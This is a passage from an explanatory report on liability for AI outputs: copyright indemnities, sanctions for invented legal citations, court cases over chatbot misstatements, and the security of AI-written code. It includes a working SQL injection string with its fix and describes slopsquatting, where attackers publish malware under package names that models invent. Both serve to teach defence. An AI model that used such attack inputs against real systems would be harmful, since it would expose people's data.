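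The claim that a provider contributed to its users' infringement has since become harder to win. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a case about an internet provider whose subscribers shared music, the Supreme Court held that a company must intend the infringement, which can be shown if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. AI providers can still be liable for making copies themselves, but they will argue that the user makes the copy by asking for it. If a court accepts that argument, the deployer becomes the main defendant, and the provider may have to pay only under its indemnity.

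### What the six providers promise

All six companies promise to defend certain business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay the resulting judgment or settlement. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment adds outputs to an older promise to defend customers against claims that its products themselves infringe. Google makes one promise about outputs and another about its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic cover both in their business terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the services it covers by name, and Adobe (2024) covers its image generator, Firefly.

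| Provider | Covered products | Training data as well as outputs? | Cap? | What removes or narrows the cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Paid business Copilots, eligible Azure OpenAI models | Under its older promise | Depends on the licence agreement | Filters off; edits likely to infringe; no rights to inputs or fine-tuning data; trade mark claims; free products |
| Google | Listed paid services, including Gemini, Imagen and Veo | Yes | Depends on the main agreement | Filters off; any edit; no rights to customisation data; trade mark claims; use after a complaint; free and preview services |
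| OpenAI | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Yes | No | Filters off; any edit; combination with other products; no rights to inputs or fine-tuning files; trade mark claims; beta services |
| Anthropic | Paid use under its commercial terms | Yes | No | Claims arising from the customer's edits, inputs, model changes or combinations; trade mark claims; patented inventions in outputs |
| AWS | Listed Amazon services, including Nova, Titan and Kiro | Its AI clause covers outputs only | No | Filters off; infringing inputs; fine-tuning that caused the infringement; trade mark claims; complaints already received; free tiers |
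| Adobe | Firefly, on eligible plans | Its Firefly clause covers outputs only | Depends on the contract | Claims arising from edits; ineligible plans and features. Trade mark claims are covered |

*Fine-tuning* is further training on the customer's own data. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI allow it if the customer has the rights to that data. Amazon excludes a claim only if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning. That could be hard for either side to prove, because nobody can easily tell which training run a model learned a particular sentence from.

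Editing is a more common problem. Providers tell customers to review and correct outputs, but customers can lose their cover by doing so. Google covers only "unmodified" output, and OpenAI's promise does not apply "where" the customer has modified the output. On a literal reading of these terms, Tarnholt would lose its cover for the corrosion section if an engineer changed inches to millimetres. Anthropic's wording is more favourable to the customer because it excludes a claim only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the edit, and a copyright claim would not arise from converting a unit.

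OpenAI also excludes output that the customer has combined with other companies' products or services. Nearly every integrator does this when it builds an application on OpenAI's API, the connection through which software sends requests to the model. Under a literal reading, the API indemnity would cover very little, so an arbitrator would probably read the exclusion more narrowly. An integrator that can negotiate should still ask for Anthropic's wording.

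Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all refuse cover if the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. This condition should not exclude undetectable copying, but it gives deployers a reason not to check for copying at all. A deployer that runs a plagiarism checker and ignores a match loses its cover, while one that never runs a checker may keep it, unless the provider can show that a reasonable business would have run one.

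Coverage can depend as much on small differences between plans as on the exclusions. OpenAI's output indemnity lists its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans but not ChatGPT Business, which smaller companies are more likely to buy. Among Creative Cloud for teams and enterprise customers, Adobe limits the Firefly indemnity to those who bought particular plans. Providers also change which products they cover. According to ConductAtlas, AWS added two agents, for software operations and security, to its list on 20 August 2026.

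The same product may also offer models from several companies. AWS sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service, but under those companies' terms. Google's indemnities do not apply to models that it offers under separate terms, such as open-source licences. Adobe covers certain partner models under a separate contract. That cover is limited to patents, copyright, moral rights and similar rights, whereas Adobe's Firefly indemnity includes trade marks, publicity and privacy. A designer who switches models within a product may therefore change who, if anyone, will pay if the image infringes.

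### One claim, from letter to payment

Suppose Tarnholt stops using its integrator and builds its own drafting tool on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. To keep Microsoft's copyright cover, Tarnholt must give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright. It must also test the tool for copied third-party content, fix any significant copying and keep the test report. Two filters must be set to block what they detect, one for protected text and the other for attempts to get round the safeguards.

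In March the tool drafts the corrosion section, and Tarnholt sends the report to its client. In September the handbook's publisher writes to Tarnholt, identifies the four paragraphs and demands €60,000. Tarnholt stops distributing the report and forwards the letter to Microsoft the same day. (Speed matters with other providers too. Anthropic's duty to pay can lapse if late notice seriously harms the defence.)

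Microsoft asks for proof that Tarnholt met the conditions. Tarnholt sends the test report, the standing instruction and the filter settings, and shows that it had the right to use the documents it gave the model. Microsoft takes over the defence, spends €40,000 on lawyers and settles for €45,000. Tarnholt pays none of that €85,000, but it pays €15,000 to rewrite the disputed report because the promise covers the publisher's claim and not the cost of replacing the work.

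Tarnholt could have lost this cover by using a faster setting. Normally the filter checks text before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the text appears at once and the filter checks it in the background. Suppose a developer had chosen that mode, the filter had flagged the corrosion section a few seconds after an engineer copied it into the report, and the warning had gone to a technical log that nobody read. Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags afterwards, so on the same figures Tarnholt would have borne the full €100,000. If the flagged text had been code, Tarnholt could have kept the cover by complying with the licence that the filter cited.

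Tarnholt could also have lost the cover by leaving the tool's settings unchanged. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) points out that Microsoft keeps its list of required safeguards on a separate page, so the list can change while the contract stays the same. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard on an existing service, but a requirement for a new feature can apply at launch. If Microsoft had added a safeguard for the existing service the previous August, the deadline would have passed in February, a month before the tool drafted the corrosion section. Tarnholt would then have lost the cover with the same settings that had originally qualified for it.

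The publisher might also sue Tarnholt's client, which has no contract with Microsoft. The client would then claim against Tarnholt, and Microsoft could argue that this claim is for breach of contract, which its intellectual property indemnity doesn't cover. Deployers that buy through an integrator are in a similar position to the client, because the provider's indemnity normally protects only the integrator. Anthropic's indemnity, for example, covers its customer and the customer's personnel, successors and assigns, but not the customer's own customers.

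### Whether any provider has paid

No provider is publicly known to have paid a claim under one of these indemnities, but this is only weak evidence that payments are rare. AWS and Anthropic reserve the right to control the defence, and companies usually keep settlements confidential, so a provider could settle a customer's dispute without the public learning of it.

Still, claims against customers seem to be uncommon. The best-known lawsuits are against the providers, which have more money than most deployers and whose training affects every work a rights holder owns. A publisher that finds four copied paragraphs in one consultant's report has much less to gain from suing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement resolved claims about its own conduct, not claims against its customers.

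The indemnities are therefore largely untested. A deployer cannot look up how strictly a provider applies the rule on edits, or how much evidence it demands about filter settings. AWS indemnifies only customers who keep enough records to show that they qualify, and any deployer would be wise to save its settings and the applicable terms whenever either changes.

### Why copyright and not accuracy

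Providers most openly cite sales as the reason for their indemnities. Microsoft (2023) said in announcing its commitment that customers were asking whether they could use Copilot's output without worrying about copyright claims. All six companies announced cover for outputs between June and December 2023, apparently competing for the same worried customers. But customers also worry about false outputs, and large ones ask integrators for promises about accuracy, so demand alone cannot explain the difference.

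Providers also have more control over copying, because they choose the training data and can block outputs that match it. Adobe quotes its then general counsel, Dana Rao, as saying that it will indemnify Firefly's output "because we know where we got it". The conditions about filters fit this explanation, since they keep the provider's controls in place. Adobe's cover for partner models fits less well, because Adobe did not train those models. Providers control much of what makes a model inaccurate, too.

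A stronger explanation is that copyright indemnities cost providers little. Rights holders already sue providers over training, so providers have to fight the main legal questions whether or not they protect their customers. By taking over a customer's case, a provider can also prevent a weak defense from setting a damaging precedent. No provider has published what its indemnities cost, but the lack of known payments is consistent with a low cost.

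False outputs are far more common than infringing ones, and the losses they cause have no natural limit. A provider that rarely knows what depends on an answer cannot easily set one price for covering those losses. Copyright losses vary too, but a licence fee or a statutory range usually gives the parties a starting point.

Under Microsoft's terms, if a failure in its online services could cause death, serious injury or physical damage, the customer uses them at its own risk and must indemnify Microsoft, without a cap, against resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. Microsoft could therefore have to indemnify a hospital against a claim that a summary copied a textbook, while the hospital would have to indemnify Microsoft against a claim that the same summary injured a patient.

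Even intellectual property cover depends on what it costs the provider. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS withdrew its protection against patent claims over video and audio encoding in several services, saying it did so "rather than raising prices". Patent claims over video formats are a familiar and costly risk, which AWS covered until the cost apparently became too high. If copyright claims against customers became equally common, providers could withdraw copyright cover too, though Anthropic's terms rule out retroactive changes.

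## False statements and invented citations

Without an indemnity like those for copyright, whoever passes on a false statement tends to bear the resulting loss. Courts have the best records of this, because lawyers around the world have been filing arguments based on invented cases since 2023.

### Why the lawyer pays for an invented case

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a US federal court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or make a serious case for changing it. The US Supreme Court called this responsibility personal and nondelegable in 1989, so a lawyer who delegates the research is still responsible for the result. The provider of the research tool makes no certification that the judge could enforce, and it usually has no part in the case.

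*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem of invented citations famous. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing the fake cases and, equally, for continuing to defend them.

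Checking that a case exists costs almost nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from Free Law Project, an American nonprofit that publishes court records. The tool looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Using a trusted brand does not excuse a lawyer from checking. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold to law firms, and the federal appeals court said that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

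### How many cases, and how large the sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the database that courts and journalists usually cite. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

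The number of recorded cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the last quarter had more than five weeks left and some decisions take time to reach the database. The database also contains only errors that a court noticed, and an invented case is the easiest kind of error to notice.

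Most fines are small. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, went through the American entries in October and found 158 that involved lawyers and listed a dollar amount. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. These amounts include both fines and awards of legal fees.

Other penalties are more severe. In June the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. An Ontario lawyer must pay C$31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert quoted in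 Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Sanctions occasionally work as compensation. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after the judge had ended the case over them. But a client whose case ends this way gets nothing from the sanction and has to sue the lawyer for negligence.

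References are just as easy to check in academic publishing, but there is no comparable penalty for inventing them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references added in 2025 were to works that do not exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

### Real cases that do not support the argument

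A harder error to catch is a real case cited for a proposition it does not support. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

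The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 people, so the judge excused it from joint responsibility but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Deployers can take some comfort that good procedures protected the firm even though they failed to stop the error. But the procedures protected it only from a sanction, and a client who lost money could still have brought a claim.

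Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Confirming that the cases exist takes a minute each and costs $150. Reading them closely enough to confirm that they support the argument might take 20 minutes each and cost $3,000, which equals the median sanction. A lawyer who considered only the fine, and expected to be caught less than every time, would therefore skip the close reading. The rest of the incentive has to come from the risk to the client's case and the lawyer's licence.

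Lawyers had to read the cases they cited before AI too, but whoever found a case had usually read some of it while searching. AI research tools save time partly by removing that step. Hicks also points to errors that even careful reading of the cited cases may miss. In a recent test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice such errors.

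The best-known error rates for legal research tools are out of date. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The tools retrieved real documents before answering, which their sellers had presented as a cure for hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if its source did not support it, so the figure includes misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

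In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave three legal research products and ChatGPT overall scores of 74% to 78% on questions about American law, compared with 69% for lawyers. The scores combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so they measure something slightly different from the older figures, and subtracting them from 100% does not give an error rate. The test left out Westlaw and Lexis, and independent figures for their current versions are scarce. A law firm that wants them has to run its own test, with the same limits as Tarnholt's.

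### When a company's system misinforms its customers

Outside the courtroom, a business that passes on a false statement usually owes something to the person who believed it. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

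Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that another page of its website had the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 he held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

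The airline could have detected the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own fare rules. A deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would leave less room for that argument, since Schneier thinks a company should answer for its AI agents as it does for human staff. Otherwise, it could escape liability by replacing people with machines. The comparison is a good one, but an employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness, not for every honest mistake, so somebody still has to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine.

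Deloitte's report for the Australian government raises the same problem between businesses. *Classroom Edition 4 Why Do AI Models Hallucinate*, from the newsletter dustincoledata, adds that the report misspelt the name of the judge to whom it attributed the invented words. Deloitte corrected the report and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed that the work had involved a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted. The department still held Deloitte responsible because Deloitte had promised the report.

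A refund is a modest remedy, and it sufficed here because the department said that the report's findings and recommendations still stood. If Tarnholt refunded its whole fee to a client that had lost €2 million by relying on an invented corrosion limit, the client would still have most of its loss. Two other large firms withdrew publications in 2026 without any known claim. According to the same newsletter, 16 of 27 citations in an EY report were fabricated, misattributed or broken, and only 5 of 45 in a KPMG report checked out. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, hallucinations, notes a warning from GPTZero that such citations are becoming more common. (GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text.)

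### Claims against providers for their own systems' statements

On 28 May the Munich I Regional Court (2026) barred Google from repeating false claims about two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results, which described the publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to subscription traps. Google's system had apparently confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the cited pages made the connection.

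German law normally requires a search engine to act only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The court refused Google that protection because the overview was Google's own statement, written in its own words and containing claims that appeared in no source. Otherwise, people harmed by such claims would have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made those claims. The court also noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but had not done so, even after the publishers complained.

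The publishers won an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no compensation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that they lost on two points. One concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not think damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The judgment is an interim ruling at first instance, and So (2026) reported on 15 June in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

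Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin rejected a perfume maker's trade mark claim over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Berlin judges thought a reasonably observant user would recognise the text as a summary of other people's websites. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Berlin overviews stayed close to the linked pages while the Munich one added accusations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own would encourage companies to suppress too much. That concern is fair for accurate summaries, but readers lose little when a provider suppresses an accusation that no source supports.

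Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds similar reasoning in decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That goes further than the Munich ruling, where Google was both provider and deployer and the court relied on the fact that only Google could influence its algorithms. A shop that displays an integrator's chatbot has no such control, although it has chosen to put the answers on its website.

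American law has so far been more favourable to providers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had access to the real complaint, soon established that the accusation was false, and never published it. Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, given its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

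A court in China reached a similar result when a student sued over wrong information about a university campus. The chatbot's replies had included an assurance that the information was right and a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. As Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system is not a legal person. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so the student had to prove fault. European courts face a related dispute over whether information is a product. The provider had displayed warnings and taken steps against hallucinations, and the student had shown no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

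### Whether users should have checked

In each of these cases, somebody argued or assumed that sensible people know AI makes mistakes. The courts gave that knowledge very different weight.

| Case | Court and status | Outcome | Weight given to users' ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Small-claims tribunal in British Columbia; airline said it would comply | Customer won | None. Customers need not check one page against another |
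| *Walters* | Georgia trial court; no reported appeal ruling | OpenAI won | High. The reader had warnings and the real document |
| Hangzhou student | First-instance court; final | Provider won | High. Warnings helped to show reasonable care |
| Munich publishers | Regional court, interim; Google set to appeal in June | Publishers won most points | Very little. Readers had no reason to doubt the answer |
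| Berlin perfumes | Regional court, interim | Google won | Some. Users knew that the text summarised other sites |

The Munich court accepted that users could follow the links and might even know that they should, but it held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement that further research could disprove. German law already protects people from a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers see only the front page. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

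Walters and the publishers were both outsiders who had never seen a warning, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. The audience explains more of it. Riehl was one sceptical journalist who learned the truth, while anyone who searched for the publishers could have read the overview and believed it. If Riehl had published the accusation, Walters would have had a much stronger claim against him, and perhaps a somewhat stronger one against OpenAI.

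This matters because providers' contracts require deployers to warn their own users about errors. *Walters* and the Hangzhou ruling suggest that such warnings mainly protect the provider. They may give less protection to a business like Air Canada, whose customers reasonably expect it to know its own prices. They would protect Tarnholt even less, because its client is paying for an engineer's judgment and would have little use for a report it had to research again.

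### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may give American defendants another defence. It stops courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied, so a person defamed in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the platform. The protection does not cover information that the defendant helped to create or develop, even in part.

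A language model composes new sentences, so it is hard to describe them as somebody else's information. Schneier likewise argues that Google's overviews rewrite other people's words much as a newspaper would. When the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would fall outside the protection for other people's information, though his remark was not a ruling. Providers can reply that a model only processes what other people have written, at a user's request. That reply is fairly strong when the model closely summarizes a web page, but weak when it makes an accusation that appears on no page.

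No court has authoritatively decided whether Section 230 covers a model's output. Terms.Law's *AI Vendor Contracts*, a memo by a California lawyer, reads *Walters* as treating ChatGPT's output as OpenAI's own content. But OpenAI had not relied on Section 230, so the judge did not have to decide whether it applied.

If courts hold that the provider is the author, deployers could benefit, because Section 230 also protects users of online services. A business that merely displays a model's answer might claim that the provider supplied it. If that claim succeeded, the injured person would have to sue the provider. The argument gets weaker the more the deployer contributes, for example by writing detailed instructions for the chatbot or adopting its text as the deployer's own report. It would not help Tarnholt against its client, because Section 230 does not excuse a company from its contractual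 promises.

Canada has no equivalent statute, and a pending lawsuit there could test the provider's position more directly. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

### Whether anyone has recovered from a provider

No sanctioned lawyer or sued business is publicly known to have recovered losses from an AI provider. Terms.Law notes that *Mata* led to no lawsuit against the vendor. Air Canada is not known to have made a claim against whoever supplied its chatbot, and neither Deloitte nor the Australian department is known to have made one against Microsoft or OpenAI. Private settlements could exist, but they are probably rare.

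A lawyer who tried to recover a sanction from the provider would have to explain why the provider should pay for a search that the lawyer had skipped. Courts in many legal systems are also reluctant to let people pass on a penalty for their own misconduct, and the provider's accuracy disclaimer would be another obstacle. The median sanction is $3,000, so the claim would probably cost more than it could recover. Professional indemnity insurance is more likely to pay, at least for a client's negligence claim.

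Tarnholt would have a better argument if it had checked everything that it reasonably could, but it would still need a promise to sue on. Terms.Law describes vendors that do accept some liability for hallucinations, provided that the customer uses specified safeguards, such as human review. Its author aims for a separate cap of three to five times the annual fee. For Tarnholt that would be €360,000 to €600,000, or 18% to 30% of its loss, against 6% under the usual cap. (These are one lawyer's impressions of negotiated contracts, so they do not show how many customers get such terms.)

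The same memo recommends a clause in which the vendor states that it has disclosed every significant pattern of hallucination it knows about and agrees to keep the list up to date. This clause may help more with hidden failures. If Tarnholt later learned that the vendor had known its model invented corrosion limits for certain alloys, it could sue for a broken promise without having to show that the model should have been more accurate. It would still have to prove what the vendor knew, and a vendor that had never looked for the pattern would not have broken the promise.

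## Insecure code

Insecure code is harder to catch than an invented court case, which anyone can expose by looking it up. The code usually does what the customer asked and passes its tests, and nothing goes wrong until someone enters input that no ordinary user would.

### How working code can be insecure

Suppose Tarnholt writes a small program that a client installs on its own server. The client's customers enter the access code from their invoice to see their inspection report. Tarnholt's coding assistant writes the first query below. The second query is the standard fix.

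```python
# Unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM reports WHERE code = '" + code + "'")

# Repaired
db.execute("SELECT * FROM reports WHERE code = ?", (code,))
```

A customer who enters `K7312` gets the right report from either version. An attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1`. The unsafe version pastes this into the query, which then matches every report whose code is "x" or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker gets every customer's report. The repaired version passes the text to the database separately, only as a value to look up, which matches no report. Programmers call this attack *SQL injection* (SQL is the language of the query) and have known the repair for more than twenty years.

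Tarnholt would test some valid codes and some invalid ones, and both versions would pass. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) explains why this happens so often. Functional tests compare a program's output with the intended output, but vulnerabilities typically come from unsafe handling of data or missing permission checks. More tests of the same kind would not help, because attackers make unusual lookups. Even 30,000 ordinary lookups without a failure would show only that ordinary lookups rarely fail.

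The flaw can also stay harmless for a long time. For example, the client's own staff might be the only users for the first nine months, and trouble would start when the client opens the program to the internet.

### How often models write insecure code

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the software should do and never mentioned security. The agents filled in a function, wrote whole files or rebuilt a larger part of a program, and the researchers then ran hidden functional tests and simulated attacks. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that both worked and resisted the attacks for 25.1% of tasks. The others managed 16.4% to 24.7%. (Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's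 attempts, which also lowered its score.)

Insecure code can look like careful work. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports files in YAML, a common text format. It wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it had chosen a loader that creates whatever program objects an uploaded file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe loader for the same task and passed.

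Simpler tasks produce much lower figures. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 single-function tasks, 100 times each, producing 380,800 programs. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Wu's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code for about 64% of tasks. The choice of tasks therefore matters far more than the choice between these two models. Tarnholt cannot use either benchmark to estimate what share of its own programs have a security hole, because both sets of tasks concentrate on places where a hole is likely.

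Newer models are safer overall, but an upgrade can bring back an old flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues closely examined 16 categories of weakness and found that GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of them. They advise developers to repeat their security checks every time they change models.

They also found a flaw that better library design nearly removes. In tasks that required checking a login token's signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, against 4% of the Python ones. The Python library does not read a token until the programmer specifies which signing method to accept, so the models almost always specified one.

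### What reviewers and scanners catch

People who use coding assistants tend to overrate the code they produce. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, describes an older experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote markedly less secure programs than people without one, but were more inclined to trust their programs. The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed most of the hidden defects even in short functions, while the largest tasks in Wu's benchmark required about 4,100 lines of code on average.

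Automated scanners do not reliably catch insecure code. Many of them compare code with a list of known insecure patterns, so they miss flaws that match none of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot, in which the widely used scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Unlike ordinary reviewers, the inspectors knew which weakness to look for. Another detector found 79% of the flaws that people had labelled, so a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure unless the deployer knows how well that scanner detects the kind of flaw in question.

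Having one model review another's code may help, as Wu and colleagues suggest. For 44.0% of their tasks, at least one of the six agents wrote secure code, well above the best single agent's rate. But their experiment did not test review, and writing secure code is a different skill from noticing flaws in another model's code.

The agents did worst where security depended on a rule that nobody had told them. On tasks where the danger was revealing information the program should withhold, only 0.7% of their attempts produced code that was both working and secure. A scanner cannot determine whether a customer may see the inspector's home address, but Tarnholt can ask the client, so this flaw is easy to prevent even though it is nearly invisible in the code.

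### Packages that do not exist

Coding assistants also recommend packages, ready-made software that programmers download from public registries, and some of these packages do not exist. Usually the programmer just gets an error message, but anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can therefore ask models for code, collect the made-up package names and publish malicious software under them. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term *slopsquatting* for this.

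Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same questions and checked the packages in 199,840 answers against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach several providers' customers.

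Actual attacks look much rarer. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and Churilov found malware under one name registered after the models had produced it. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and each name is equally likely to be among the registered 1%, about one answer in 3,000 points to a package that someone has since created, perhaps innocently in most cases. But attackers would pick the names that models invent most often, so that average could understate the danger. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

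Checking whether a package exists takes seconds, but the check fails in the most important case, when an attacker has already registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore follow it with a program that judges whether a package looks suspicious from its name and registry record. The models they tested, which run on a user's own computer, invented packages at rates of 0% to 10% on routine requests and 40% to 73% on requests designed to make them do so.

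Providers could prevent much of this. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model while it writes, so that it never invents a package name. That would be more efficient than having every customer build its own check, but providers would still need a way to exclude real packages that are malicious.

### What the maker of the coding tool owes

In the tenth month, an attacker uses the unsafe query to download every inspection report. The client spends €300,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to its customers. The attacker will probably never pay, so the client sues Tarnholt, which sold it the program. Tarnholt may owe the full amount unless its contract with the client caps its liability, because a business that sells software is normally liable for defects in it, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

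Suppose Tarnholt's ten programmers used Cursor at $40 a month each. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor make the user responsible for "bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions and disclaim any promise that they are secure. They also exclude consequential loss and cap liability for other losses at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Tarnholt could recover at most $2,400, less than 1% of its loss, and only if the disclaimer did not bar its claim.

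Another clause deals with a feature that runs suggested code without asking first. A user who turns it on accepts the risk of "security vulnerabilities" by name. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement fall under that instead. The clause on suggestions has the same wording in a version dated 3 September 2026, which ConductAtlas has archived. (A page on Anysphere's website now has the title "Cursor is now Grok Build", so customers should check which terms apply to them.)

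Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms for Claude Code and Codex cap each company's liability at twelve months' fees, which would be $4,800 at the same price. The disclaimers are much the same. If Claude Code had copied the line from copyrighted code, Anthropic would normally have had to defend Tarnholt against the copyright claim, but it makes no such promise about security flaws that let a thief in.

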